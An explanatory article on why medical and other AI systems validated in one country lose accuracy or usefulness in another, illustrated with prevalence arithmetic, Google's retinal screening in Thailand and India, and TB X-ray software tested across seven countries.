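# Why AI systems validated in one country underperform or cause harm in another

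## What a validation study shows, and what changes at a border

External validity is the degree to which a result found in one setting holds in another. A setting includes the place where someone tests or uses a system and the people, equipment, staff, rules and habits there. External validity matters for artificial intelligence (AI) when a developer tests a system in one country and a hospital, bank or ministry uses it in another. Even after a sound test, the system may miss sick people in the new country, reject usable photographs or misjudge who will repay a loan. Researchers have reported such failures in medical imaging, credit scoring, farming, speech recognition and general language models, but they have also reported systems that performed nearly as well in a new country.

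Much of the vocabulary comes from medical statistics, and one invented screening test is enough to introduce it.

### An imaginary test for anaemia

Suppose a company in country A builds a phone app that photographs the inside of the lower eyelid and estimates the probability of severe anaemia. This shortage of haemoglobin in the blood turns the lining of the eyelid pale. The company collects 20,000 photographs from clinics in A, and a laboratory measures each person's haemoglobin. The laboratory test is the reference standard, the procedure that decides who counts as a case.

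The engineers use 16,000 of these photographs as training data. A program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its estimates match the blood results as closely as possible. The engineers use another 2,000 photographs to choose between versions of the model. (Machine-learning engineers call these the "validation set", but in medicine validation means testing a model after that choice.) They keep the last 2,000 unused until the internal test to check for overfitting. A flexible model can fit the quirks of its training examples so closely that its results on them are a poor guide to how it will perform on new people.

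The 2,000 photographs in the internal test come from the same clinics, phones and nurses as the training data. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) explains that a random split puts the same population in both the training and test sets. The internal test therefore cannot show how the model performs in a different population. For that, the company needs external validation, which means testing the finished model on data from a setting that supplied none of its training data, such as a hospital in country B.

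External validation is better evidence, but it also has gaps. If both hospitals photograph only patients who are well enough to walk in, both datasets lack the sickest people, and testing on either one won't reveal the omission. Dockès and colleagues therefore call an independent dataset a useful check but "no silver bullet". Researchers also tend to pick external datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the place where the system will be used. A buyer in country C learns more from local validation, which tests the system where people will use it, either before or during that use.

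### Four ways to score the app

The app reports a probability, but a nurse has to decide whether to send someone for a blood test. The company therefore sets a threshold, say 10%, above which an output counts as positive. Choosing the threshold means judging how many needless tests are acceptable to find one case. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains that acting at a 10% probability means accepting up to nine needless interventions for each one that finds a case. A country with few laboratories might reasonably want a higher threshold.

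Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags. At the fixed threshold, the app flags 90 of every 100 anaemic people in the internal test. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test leaves unflagged, here 70 of every 100. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity.

The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen anaemic person a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The app's AUC is 0.88. The curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every possible threshold. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it doesn't measure whether the probabilities themselves are right.

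Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If the app is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 of the people it gives a 20% probability of anaemia will be anaemic. A model can rank people well and still be badly calibrated, and the reverse also happens.

### The same app at two prevalences

Five things can change when the app is used outside country A: the inputs, the prevalence, the relation between input and outcome, the reference standard, and the service around the app. Prevalence, the share of the tested population that has the condition, is discussed first because arithmetic alone can show its effect.

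In A, where hookworm and malaria are common, 22.8% of the people the clinics test have severe anaemia. In B, which has controlled both, 1% do. Assume each country tests 10,000 people and everything else is identical, including the 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity.

| | Country A (22.8%) | Country B (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| People with severe anaemia | 2,280 | 100 |
| Cases flagged | 2,052 | 90 |
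| Cases missed | 228 | 10 |
| People without it | 7,720 | 9,900 |
| False alarms | 2,316 | 2,970 |
| All positives | 4,368 | 3,060 |
| Share of positives that are true | 47% | 3% |

The last row is the positive predictive value. As a formula:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

For A this gives 0.2052 ÷ 0.4368, or 47%, and for B 0.009 ÷ 0.306, or 2.9%. The model and the phone are the same in both places, but just under half of positive results in A are correct, while a nurse in B sends 33 healthy people for a blood test for each anaemic person found.

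By the company's own standard, B would do better to leave the app switched off. The threshold is based on an exchange rate of nine needless blood tests for one case found. In A, the app finds 2,052 cases and raises 2,316 false alarms. Subtracting one case for every nine false alarms (2,316 ÷ 9, or about 257) leaves a balance of about 1,795, compared with 1,422 if everybody were sent for a blood test. In B, the app finds 90 cases, but the deduction for false alarms is 330, so the balance is minus 240. Statisticians call this balance, divided by the number of people tested, the net benefit.

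The app is also miscalibrated in B. When only prevalence changes, Bayes' rule multiplies everyone's odds of being anaemic by the same factor, the ratio of the two countries' background odds, which is about 0.034 here. A person the app scores at 10% therefore has a true probability of about 0.4% in B. To keep the original exchange rate, B would have to raise the threshold on the uncorrected score to about 76%, and the app would then miss more cases than before.

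None of this changes the AUC, because multiplying everyone's odds by the same factor keeps the scores in the same order. A study in B would again report 0.88. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) artificially varied the prevalence in 30 medical imaging tasks. Calibration worsened and thresholds tuned on the old data were no longer the best ones, while AUC stayed reliable. Correcting these problems requires an estimate of the local prevalence and a recalculation, but no new labelled images, so long as the disease looks the same in both places.

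The burden of false positives in a country also affects which test it should choose. In *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, Bentley, Catanzaro and Ganiats (2012) calculated the effect of switching from one blood test for latent tuberculosis to another that is more sensitive but less specific. Each extra case found would come with about 38 extra false positives in the United States and about 1.5 in Ivory Coast.

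The table holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, but in practice they tend to vary with the mix of patients. People just on either side of the line between sick and well are the hardest to classify, and a population with few severe cases has a larger share of its cases near that line. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) shows by simulation that a test developed among sicker people will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity in a healthier population. Sensitivity and specificity in B will therefore probably not be exactly 90% and 70%, and the 3% is more a guide to the size of the problem than a forecast.

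### Photographs, disease, referees and clinics

Suppose instead that prevalence is the same in A and B but the inputs differ. The phones in B are cheaper and the clinics darker, so the photographs are blurred, and the patients are older. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) use "population shift" for a difference in the patients and "acquisition shift" for a difference in the equipment. A change in the kinds of inputs is called input shift, or covariate shift, if a given photograph still means what it did before. A flexible model may cope if its training data included some blurred photographs and some older patients, but there is no guarantee for kinds of variation absent from training.

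AUC is an unreliable sign of this kind of problem. It falls if the blur hides the paleness, but it can also fall when the photographs are fine, because B's patients are more alike than A's were and so harder to rank.

The AUC can stay the same while the app becomes useless. Suppose B's phones add a warm tint that makes every eyelid look redder, and the model gives each person a fifth of the probability it would have given from an untinted photograph. An anaemic woman who should have scored 40% scores 8%, falls under the 10% threshold and goes home. The ranking doesn't change, so the AUC is still 0.88, but sensitivity has collapsed. Van Calster and colleagues give a more extreme example using a model for ovarian cancer. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUC, but it would steer even women at extremely high risk away from advanced surgery.

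Strictly speaking, the tint is more than input shift, because a given shade of red on the screen goes with more anaemia in B than in A. This is a small case of relation shift (or concept shift), a change in how an input relates to the outcome. An eye infection that is common in B and rare in A is a clearer case. The infection reddens the lining of the eyelid, so an anaemic person who has it looks healthy on any camera.

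Relation shift also appears when a model has relied on something that was never a sign of disease. For example, the sickest patients in A may have been on a ward with its own phone, and the model may have learned to associate that phone's faint colour cast with disease. In B, one phone photographs everybody, so the colour cast no longer helps the model identify disease. *Generalization in medical AI* (Behar, Levy and Celi, 2023) describes a real pneumonia model that had learned to recognise hospital-specific markers on X-rays and did worse at unfamiliar hospitals.

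A change in prevalence also alters the probability of anaemia for a given photograph, but by one known factor that a single correction can undo. Relation shift has no such general correction. Thousands of new photographs from B will not reveal it on their own, because they show how eyelids look in B but not who is anaemic. Detecting it requires blood tests. Once those are done, relation shift usually shows up as a lower AUC, which makes it easier to notice than the tint.

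The two countries may also classify the same blood result differently. Suppose the laboratory in A counts anaemia as severe below 80 grams of haemoglobin per litre, while the health ministry in B uses 70. If the app flags a woman at 75, it is correct in A and raises a false alarm in B, with the same photograph and the same score. The AUC in B may even rise, because the remaining cases are the palest and the easiest to rank, while more of the app's positives are false alarms. Classification is less consistent still when the reference standard is a person's opinion. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites an exercise in which seven expert radiologists all agreed about pneumonia on only 52 of 100 chest X-rays. Part of a reported drop in accuracy between two countries can therefore come from differences in their reference standards,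 and a real drop can be hidden if both standards make the same mistake.

The last difference is in local conditions that the data don't record. In A the phone signal is good, the laboratory is down the corridor and the pharmacy stocks iron. In B the power fails most afternoons and the laboratory is four hours away by bus. If B's nurses obtain a usable photograph and a result for 80% of people, the app flags 90% of the cases among them, and half of the people flagged make the journey, then 36 of every 100 anaemic people reach a laboratory (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5). A validation study that scores the photographs with results will still give an AUC of 0.88 and a sensitivity of 90%, because its data leave out the people without a result. Google's eye-disease screening software met this kind of obstacle in Thai clinics. Behar and colleagues argue that no external dataset can show whether a model is useful,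 because that depends on how each institution turns an output into a test or a treatment.

### Wrong outputs, failed services and injured people

"The app did worse in B" can therefore mean three things, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Accuracy loss means that more outputs disagree with the reference standard. Service failure means that people do not get a usable result, or that no action follows from it. Injury means that someone ends up worse off, for example sicker because of a medical test, or perhaps poorer because of a credit score or farming advice.

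Any of these can occur without the others. The app may miss a case that a midwife catches the same afternoon from the woman's breathlessness, an error that causes no injury. It may also flag a case correctly in a town where the pharmacy has run out of iron, and the woman may then bleed dangerously in childbirth even though the software made no error. Hospitals already draw finer distinctions. *Patient Safety Definitions*, from the American non-profit Institute for Healthcare Improvement, distinguishes harm incidents, which reach a patient and cause unnecessary harm, from no-harm incidents, which reach a patient but cause none, and near misses, which never reach the patient. A false alarm that a nurse spots and deletes before telling anyone is a near miss.

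Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model with good discrimination or calibration after deployment can still worsen patients' outcomes through self-fulfilling predictions. If doctors withhold a treatment from patients with a poor forecast, and those patients die because they didn't receive it, the forecast will look accurate.

Accuracy loss is the easiest of the three to document, because stored photographs and blood results are enough. Documenting service failure requires a record of everyone who sat down in front of the camera, including those who left without an answer. To show injury, researchers have to follow people for weeks or years and estimate what would have happened to them without the app, which in B might have meant a nurse examining the eyelid or no check at all. Few validation studies collect this information. A study that reports a fall in sensitivity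 from 90% in one country to 70% in another shows that the test misses 20 more of every hundred cases in the second country, but it may have no data on how many of those 20 people were harmed.

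## Google's eye-disease screening in Thailand and India

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that senses light. This damage, diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of blindness, and early treatment lowers the risk. Screening programmes photograph the retinas of people with diabetes, and a trained reader gives each photograph one of five grades: none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. The reader also looks for macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Doctors usually call the disease "referable" if the retinopathy is at least moderate or if there is macular oedema, because the patient should see a specialist.

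Google began work on software to grade these photographs in 2015. Researchers have since tested versions of it on photographs from four countries, watched nurses use it in Thai clinics and checked a sample of its results from routine use in India.

### American and French photographs

In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (2016), Gulshan, Peng and colleagues trained the first version on 128,175 photographs graded by 54 American eye doctors and trainees. The photographs came from EyePACS, a US screening network, and from three Indian eye hospitals, including Aravind Eye Hospital, which later used the software on hundreds of thousands of patients. Unlike Thailand, India was therefore never a wholly new setting for the software.

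The team tested the model on 9,963 other EyePACS photographs and on 1,748 from three French hospitals. Only the French test was external validation, since EyePACS had also supplied training data. The AUC was 0.991 on the American EyePACS photographs and 0.990 on the French ones. At the screening threshold, sensitivity was 97.5% on the American photographs and 96.1% on the French ones, and specificity was 93.4% and 93.9%, respectively.

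These results cover only photographs that the graders considered fully readable, which made up 88% of the American test set and all but three of the French photographs. Of the development photographs that the graders checked for quality, 75% were fully readable. The French photographs came from a new country but were cleaner than the training data, so they could show little about how the software would handle bad ones.

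### An archive of Thai photographs

At the time the software was tested in Thailand, the country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, half of them in Bangkok. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) tested it on photographs of 7,517 patients from the national screening programme, drawn from all 13 health regions. For moderate retinopathy or worse, the software's sensitivity was 96.8%, against 73.4% for the local doctors, nurses and technicians who graded the same photographs. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 95.6% against 98.0%.

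Part of that high sensitivity came from the reference standard. A panel of specialists settled the cases where the software and the local grader disagreed, but where the two agreed, the researchers mostly accepted their shared answer as correct. When the panel rechecked 5% of the agreed cases, it overturned 3.8% of those it rechecked. About 88% of all the photographs showed no disease or only mild disease, so even a few overlooked cases per hundred add up to many misses. After the researchers applied the panel's rate to all the agreed cases, the software's sensitivity fell by about ten points to 86.2%, and the local graders' fell to 61.1%.

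### Inside the Thai clinics

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the software. Before the clinics had it, nurses emailed photographs to a distant specialist and typically waited one or two weeks for an answer. The software could in principle give one in under ten minutes.

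*Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that in practice the software rejected more than a fifth of the photographs and gave no result for them. The article attributes this to poor lighting and the pace of work, with nurses photographing dozens of patients an hour. It also reports that the software already had a European CE mark covering Thailand.

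*From Proof of Concept to Production* describes clinics where the rooms were too bright because nurses took the pictures with the ceiling lights on. With cameras that work without eye drops, the pupil has to widen by itself, which takes a couple of minutes in the dark. In a bright room the pupil stays small, too little of the flash gets through, and the photograph has dark or blurred patches. The software did not grade photographs below a quality threshold. Under the study's original rules, a patient whose photograph was not graded had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Most Thai patients with diabetes live 100 km or more from the provincial hospitals where eye doctors usually practise, so a patient could miss a day's work because the screening room was too bright.

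Nurses retook photographs or tried to edit them. One nurse who could not get a clear photograph took two partial ones and hoped to have them read together. Slow internet connections delayed uploads, and one clinic screened only ten patients in its first two hours. Worry about the time and cost of a referral kept some patients from using the system.

Some of this trouble came from the referral rule and could be addressed without changing the model. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that the team amended the rule so that a specialist looked at each rejected photograph, along with the patient's records, before anyone had to travel.

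The nurses believed that many rejected photographs showed healthy eyes, and they were probably right about most of them. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* reports on 3,567 people whose photographs were unreadable at their first screening. At the next screening, 62% of them had no retinopathy, 10% had some and 28% had unreadable photographs again. Sending all such people home would therefore have missed disease. When the software and Thai graders in the archive study disagreed about whether a photograph was readable, specialists agreed with the software 71% of the time, so it was not clearly too strict.

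*AI in the "Real World"* (2020) argues that Google should have done more of this fieldwork before it put the software into clinics. That seems fair for the lighting problem, which one morning with a camera in a typical clinic would probably have exposed. But the clinics were taking part in a supervised study that patients had agreed to join, and such a study is a better place to find these faults than a national rollout.

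### Good accuracy and a poor service

The fieldwork ran alongside a prospective study of the software's accuracy. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, reported on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in the Thai programme. For sight-threatening disease (severe or proliferative retinopathy, or macular oedema), the software's sensitivity was 91.4% and its specificity 95.4%. As a safeguard, Thai retina specialists read the same photographs, and their sensitivity was 84.8% and their specificity 95.5%.

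These results are compatible with the nurses' complaints because sensitivity and specificity leave out people who get no result, as with the imaginary anaemia app. Suppose 100 people with sight-threatening disease come to a clinic and the software rejects 21% of photographs, from sick and healthy people alike. It grades 79 of the 100, correctly flagging 72 and missing seven. The other 21 get an appointment elsewhere. If half of them don't go, the service misses about ten people because of rejected photographs, compared with seven because of wrong grades.

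A stricter threshold for photo quality makes the system more accurate on the photographs it accepts but leaves more patients without an answer. Google set the threshold to protect accuracy, and a clinic could in principle choose a looser one.

The study also provides little evidence on whether the service as a whole improved. Its 31.5% referral rate includes patients with unreadable photographs or weak eyesight as well as those with disease. A commentary, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (Yuan and Lee, 2022), describes the expected gains, such as more patients attending their referral, as "implied but unproven". A randomised trial in Rwanda, with 275 patients who needed referral, offers some support for that gain. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* (Ansari, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) reports that 51.5% of patients attended when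 they got an AI result on the spot, against 39.6% of those who waited for a human grade. However, an instant result can only help patients whose photographs the software accepts.

The rate of unreadable photographs also varied within Thailand. Srinivasan, Surya and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras*, re-examined 19,408 photographs from the national programme and found that 20.9% were unreadable. The share was 6% for one camera model and 43% for an old two-megapixel model. Resolution cannot fully explain the difference, because 22% of the photographs from an 18-megapixel camera were also unreadable. People with unreadable photographs were older, with an average age of 66 compared with 58. Each camera photographed different patients in different rooms, so the study cannot separate the effects of the camera, the room and the patient's age.

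### Routine use in India

Aravind Eye Hospitals, in the southern state of Tamil Nadu, began working with Google and its sister company Verily in 2018. After about 600,000 screenings, *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) checked one photograph from each of 4,537 randomly chosen patients at 45 sites. Three American ophthalmologists graded every photograph. Many of the researchers worked for Google or Aravind, but few developers have published this kind of check on a product already in use.

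For severe or proliferative retinopathy, the software's sensitivity was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%. Only 3.7% of readable photographs showed disease this severe, so about half of the software's positive results at this level were wrong.

| Study | Photographs | Condition | Sensitivity | Specificity | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulshan and colleagues | US screening sites | Referable disease | 97.5% | 93.4% | 11.6% |
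| Gulshan and colleagues | French hospitals | Referable disease | 96.1% | 93.9% | 0.2% |
| Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues | Thai archive | Moderate or worse | 96.8% | 95.6% | 15.3% |
| Raumviboonsuk and colleagues | Thai clinics | Sight-threatening | 91.4% | 95.4% | Over 20% in the fieldwork |
| Brant and colleagues | Indian sites in routine use | Severe or worse | 97.0% | 96.4% | 20.9% |

Accuracy varied much less from place to place than the share of unreadable photographs did, although the rows use different conditions and the last column mixes graders' judgements with the software's.

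In India, the software rejected 20.9% of the photographs, while human graders rejected 13.1%. The software rejected 32.5% of photographs from people over 60 and 14.9% of those from younger people, perhaps because cataracts are more common in old age and older people's pupils widen less. A rejection was less of a burden on the patient than under the original Thai arrangement, because staff could take up to three photographs of each eye and then widen the pupil with drops. If the photographs were still unreadable, the patient went to a specialist.

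The graders found 146 severe or proliferative cases, and the software's results would have sent all of them to a specialist. The software graded four as moderate, which still meant a referral. Its published sensitivity of 97.0% covers only readable photographs, and four misses at that rate imply about 134 cases. The other dozen were probably people whose photographs the software had rejected, which also meant a referral. If so, about one in twelve of the severe cases in India qualified for referral because of the same kind of rejection that caused so much trouble in Thailand. A clinic that stopped referring these patients to save them the journey would need somebody to look at the photographs.

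The software missed none of 146 cases, but its true miss rate could still be as high as about 2%. Brant and colleagues estimate that at least 22,200 people with severe or proliferative disease have received a referral since 2019, and 2% of 22,200 is roughly 450 people. The zero-miss result also excludes macular oedema. When oedema is counted as sight-threatening disease, the software failed to refer 3.7% of cases.

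### The photographs on which graders disagreed

The Indian study kept a photograph only if its three graders reached a consensus. That removes hard cases, which software is most likely to get wrong.

Suppose the graders failed to agree on 200 further photographs, and that a full eye examination would have found severe disease in 20 of them. If the software called 12 of these severe and eight moderate, its sensitivity would fall from 130 out of 134 (97%) to 142 out of 154 (92%). All 20 patients would still get a referral. The software would miss a patient altogether only if it called a severe case mild or healthy, an error of at least two grades.

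Disputes that wide seem to be rare. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), specialists graded photographs separately and then agreed on a final grade. The final grade differed from the earlier majority grade by two steps in 1.5% of images and never by more. The exclusions in India therefore probably inflate the 97.0% and 96.4% more than they inflate the referral results. They may also make the photographs look slightly more readable than they were. If the software had rejected half of the hypothetical 200, its overall rejection rate would rise from 20.9% to about 22%.

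### Other products on a low-cost camera

The results from Tamil Nadu do not apply to other software. For *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues invited five companies to have their products tested in northern India on photographs from a low-cost camera. One company declined, and a product with US approval left the study after an interim check found low specificity. The remaining three products analysed photographs of 500 eyes. Human graders found retinopathy in 133 of them, while one product flagged it in 446. The best of the three had a specificity of 96% but a sensitivity of only 68%.

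The company retrained this product over four months, and the researchers then installed it at a community health centre in Punjab. They report that it detected retinopathy with a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 64.7%. That sensitivity is impossible given their own counts, because the software found retinopathy in 124 eyes and the graders found it in 189. The percentages fit the counts if sensitivity and specificity are swapped, so the product probably still missed about a third of the eyes with retinopathy. For referable disease, sensitivity was 78.9%.

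This product rejected too few photographs. It accepted photographs of all but four of 686 eyes, while the graders found those of 50 eyes unreadable, including 21 with cataracts. A patient with a cataract could therefore receive a grade based on a photograph too poor for a specialist to grade.

The study also supports the explanation that poor lighting caused problems in Thailand. Uncontrolled lighting and power problems had made 26% of photographs unreadable. After the team sealed the windows, had patients sit in the dark for at least two minutes and made other repairs, the share of readable photographs rose to 95.6%.

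Even when the photograph was readable, most referred patients did not see a doctor. The researchers reached 28 of the 64 referred patients by phone, and only nine had gone for a check. Five had visited a place with no eye care. The most common reason for not going was the harvest.

Two systems developed in Singapore show how much cameras and staff can affect accuracy. According to Ansari and colleagues, one had a sensitivity of 92% for referable disease in Zambia. The other was trained on photographs that clinical experts took with table-top cameras after widening the pupils. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* reports that the second system recognised only 63% of the eyes with referable disease when field workers in India went from house to house with a handheld camera, without drops to widen the pupils.

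### IDx-DR and the choice of grading scale

IDx-DR, an American product, was the first autonomous AI system for diabetic retinopathy that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* reports a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% in the device's main US trial. Researchers in the Netherlands then tested it on patients with type 2 diabetes in the Hoorn Diabetes Care System. Ansari and colleagues report that in this study, the device's sensitivity for referable disease was 91% when three retinal specialists graded by the criteria of EURODIAB, a European diabetes study, but 68% when they used the international scale that Google's studies also use. Specificity was similar under both, at 84% and 86% respectively.

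Both comparisons used the same device and patients, but the number of people who counted as cases differed. The study's negative predictive values (the share of negative results that are correct) were 100% under EURODIAB and 97% under the international scale. Together with the other figures, these imply that at most about 4.5% of patients had referable disease by EURODIAB's criteria and about 8% by the international ones. The device missed many of the cases added by the wider international definition.

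Compared with the American trial, the first figure alone would suggest to a Dutch buyer that the device worked slightly better in the Netherlands, while the second would suggest a serious failure. The buyer can't rely on either comparison without knowing what each study counted as referable. Definitions in other studies vary even more widely. *Test accuracy of artificial intelligence-based grading of fundus images* lists one study that counted unreadable photographs as referable.

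Human graders also differ in how they read the photographs. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* compared IDx-DR with the consensus of three Polish and three Indian ophthalmologists. The device caught 141 of 142 referable cases but flagged 332 of the 758 patients, for a specificity of about 69%. Agreement between individual doctors and the reference ranged from 0.50 to 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The 758 patients excluded another 84 whose photographs IDx-DR had rejected. When *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* counted patients with unreadable or missing photographs, every sensitivity and specificity figure fell.

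## Tuberculosis X-ray software in seven countries

The eye-disease studies defined disease and handled unreadable photographs differently, so their results are hard to compare across countries. For tuberculosis (TB), researchers have run the same products on similar patients in seven countries and checked the results against the same laboratory tests.

TB is a bacterial infection that usually affects the lungs. Laboratories confirm it in sputum, the mucus that patients cough up, either with a rapid genetic test called Xpert or by growing the bacteria in a culture, which takes weeks but can detect smaller numbers of them. Testing everybody's sputum is expensive, so many programmes take a chest X-ray first and test only the people whose X-rays suggest TB. Countries with a lot of TB often lack radiologists to read the X-rays, and more than a dozen companies sell software to do this. The World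 Health Organization (WHO) conditionally recommends such software as an alternative to human readers for people aged 15 and over.

### From an X-ray to a score

A developer trains a neural network on labelled X-rays to recognise patterns associated with TB. The network gives each new X-ray one score, from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100 depending on the product. A higher score means the X-ray is more suggestive of TB, but the score is not the probability that the person has TB. In *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) used qXR, an Indian product, in Uganda. Of 1,148 people who scored 0.9 or more and had a sputum test, 272 (24%) had TB.

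Products also score X-rays on different scales. In *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues (2024) ran 12 products on the X-rays of 774 people from a national survey in South Africa. Among the 258 who had TB, the median score was 0.95 on one product and 0.45 on another. At a threshold of 0.5, one product caught 89.1% of these cases and another caught fewer than half, according to *Beyond overall accuracy*, a review by Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026).

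Somebody therefore has to choose a threshold for each product, weighing missed cases against unnecessary sputum tests. WHO's minimum target for a triage test, used to decide which patients with symptoms get a sputum test, is 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity.

### One threshold for seven countries

*An independent, multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison of automated chest x-ray algorithms* (Worodria, Castro and colleagues, 2024) tested five products on 3,927 adults in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Vietnam. All had come to outpatient clinics with a cough lasting at least two weeks, and all gave sputum, whatever their X-rays looked like. A patient counted as having TB if Xpert or a culture found the bacteria, and as free of it only after a negative Xpert and at least two negative cultures. The developers had no access to the X-rays and had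 not used them for training. The researchers left out 308 people whose TB status was unclear and another 196 who lacked a valid score from every product.

At 90% sensitivity, with all the countries combined, the products' specificity ranged from 64.8% to 73.8%. The Dutch product CAD4TB had the highest, and qXR and the South Korean INSIGHT CXR also reached 70%.

That paper was a preprint. The published version, Worodria, Castro and colleagues (2026), *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison*, covers seven products and 3,901 people. CAD4TB's specificity hardly changed, at 73.5%, and the same three products met the target. The weakest of the seven had a specificity of only 30.9%. The published version also reports that local thresholds reduced differences between countries. The figures for individual countries below come from the preprint.

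CAD4TB met WHO's target overall, with 90% sensitivity at a threshold of 36.31 out of 100. When the researchers applied that threshold to each country separately, sensitivity ranged from 80% to 95.5% and specificity from 67% to 83.6%. Only South Africa met both parts of the target, with 93.3% sensitivity and 71.6% specificity. In Vietnam and Madagascar, the software found enough of the cases but raised too many false alarms. In the Philippines, Uganda, India and Tanzania, it missed more than one case in ten. A health ministry that read only the pooled result would not have seen that the software fell short in six of the seven countries.

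### Missed patients and extra tests in Tanzania

Tanzania had the lowest sensitivity, at 80%. Restoring it to 90% required a lower threshold, which cut specificity to 47.6%. In the Tanzanian sample, 15.6% of patients had TB, so 1,000 similar patients would include about 156 cases. Tanzania's specificity at the common threshold lay somewhere in the range for all seven countries, so two of the entries below are ranges.

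| Per 1,000 patients | Common threshold | Tanzanian threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 125 | 140 |
| Cases missed | 31 | 16 |
| People without TB sent for a sputum test | 138–279 | 442 |
| All sputum tests | 263–404 | 582 |

The lower threshold finds about 15 more patients with TB but requires roughly 180 to 320 more sputum tests, or 11 to 20 for each extra case. That may well be worthwhile. In Uganda, Sung and colleagues set thresholds at which 50 tests would find one case. A specificity of 47.6% is below WHO's target, but in a clinic where one coughing patient in six has TB, the extra tests still find many cases. Switching to qXR would help more. At 90% sensitivity, it had a specificity of 64% in Tanzania, which would mean about 140 fewer unnecessary tests per 1,000 patients than with CAD4TB.

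These figures come from very few people. Tanzania contributed only 35 confirmed cases, so 80% sensitivity means that the software caught 28 of them, and reaching 90% meant catching four more. The scores of those four patients largely determined how far the threshold had to fall. The reported margin of error for specificity, 40.3% to 55%, excludes this uncertainty because it was calculated as if the new threshold were fixed. Chance could also explain some of the gap in sensitivity, because each country's margin of error reached 90%. The researchers did not report what later happened to the 31 patients in the table whom the software missed, so it is not known whether these errors harmed them.

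### Why a new threshold helps some countries more than others

Moving a threshold changes which scores count as positive, but not their order. In Vietnam, South Africa and Madagascar, the software separated people with TB from people without it quite well, but the common threshold was too low. Raising it until sensitivity fell to 90% increased specificity to between 76.7% and 80.9%. In Tanzania, the two groups' scores overlapped much more, so no threshold could fully separate them.

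The preprint's description of the patients gives some idea of why. In the table, "bacterial load" is the share of positive Xpert tests that found a medium or high quantity of bacteria. The last two columns are for CAD4TB.

| Country | HIV | Earlier TB | Medium or high bacterial load | Sensitivity at common threshold | Specificity at 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania | 32% | 28% | 25% | 80% | 48% |
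| India | 3% | 15% | 33% | Under 90% | 64–68% |
| Philippines | 1% | 26% | 40% | Under 90% | 64–68% |
| Vietnam | 1% | 24% | 44% | Over 90% | 77–81% |
| South Africa | 38% | 32% | 52% | 93% | 77–81% |
| Uganda | 25% | 14% | 67% | Under 90% | 68% |
| Madagascar | 1% | 15% | 75% | Over 90% | 77–81% |

Differences in bacterial load are the explanation that best fits the results. People with few bacteria in their sputum tend to have less visible lung damage, and the software fell short of 90% sensitivity in the three countries with the lowest loads. At least 11 of Tanzania's 35 cases had no positive Xpert result, so only a culture had found the bacteria.

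Uganda is the exception, and HIV can explain at most part of the difference. A quarter of its patients had HIV, which can weaken the immune reaction that makes TB visible on an X-ray. Across all seven countries, CAD4TB's specificity among people with HIV was only 46% at 90% sensitivity. But HIV was even more common among South Africa's patients, and the software met the target there. The Ugandan clinic also used film until November 2022, and staff scanned the films into compressed image files before the software read them.

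Earlier TB causes false positives, because old scars can look like active disease. Chen and colleagues report that in the South African survey, qXR's specificity at a threshold of 0.5 was 87.3% among people who had never had TB and 37.3% among those who had. A higher threshold for people with scars would send fewer of them for unnecessary tests, but it would also miss some who have TB again.

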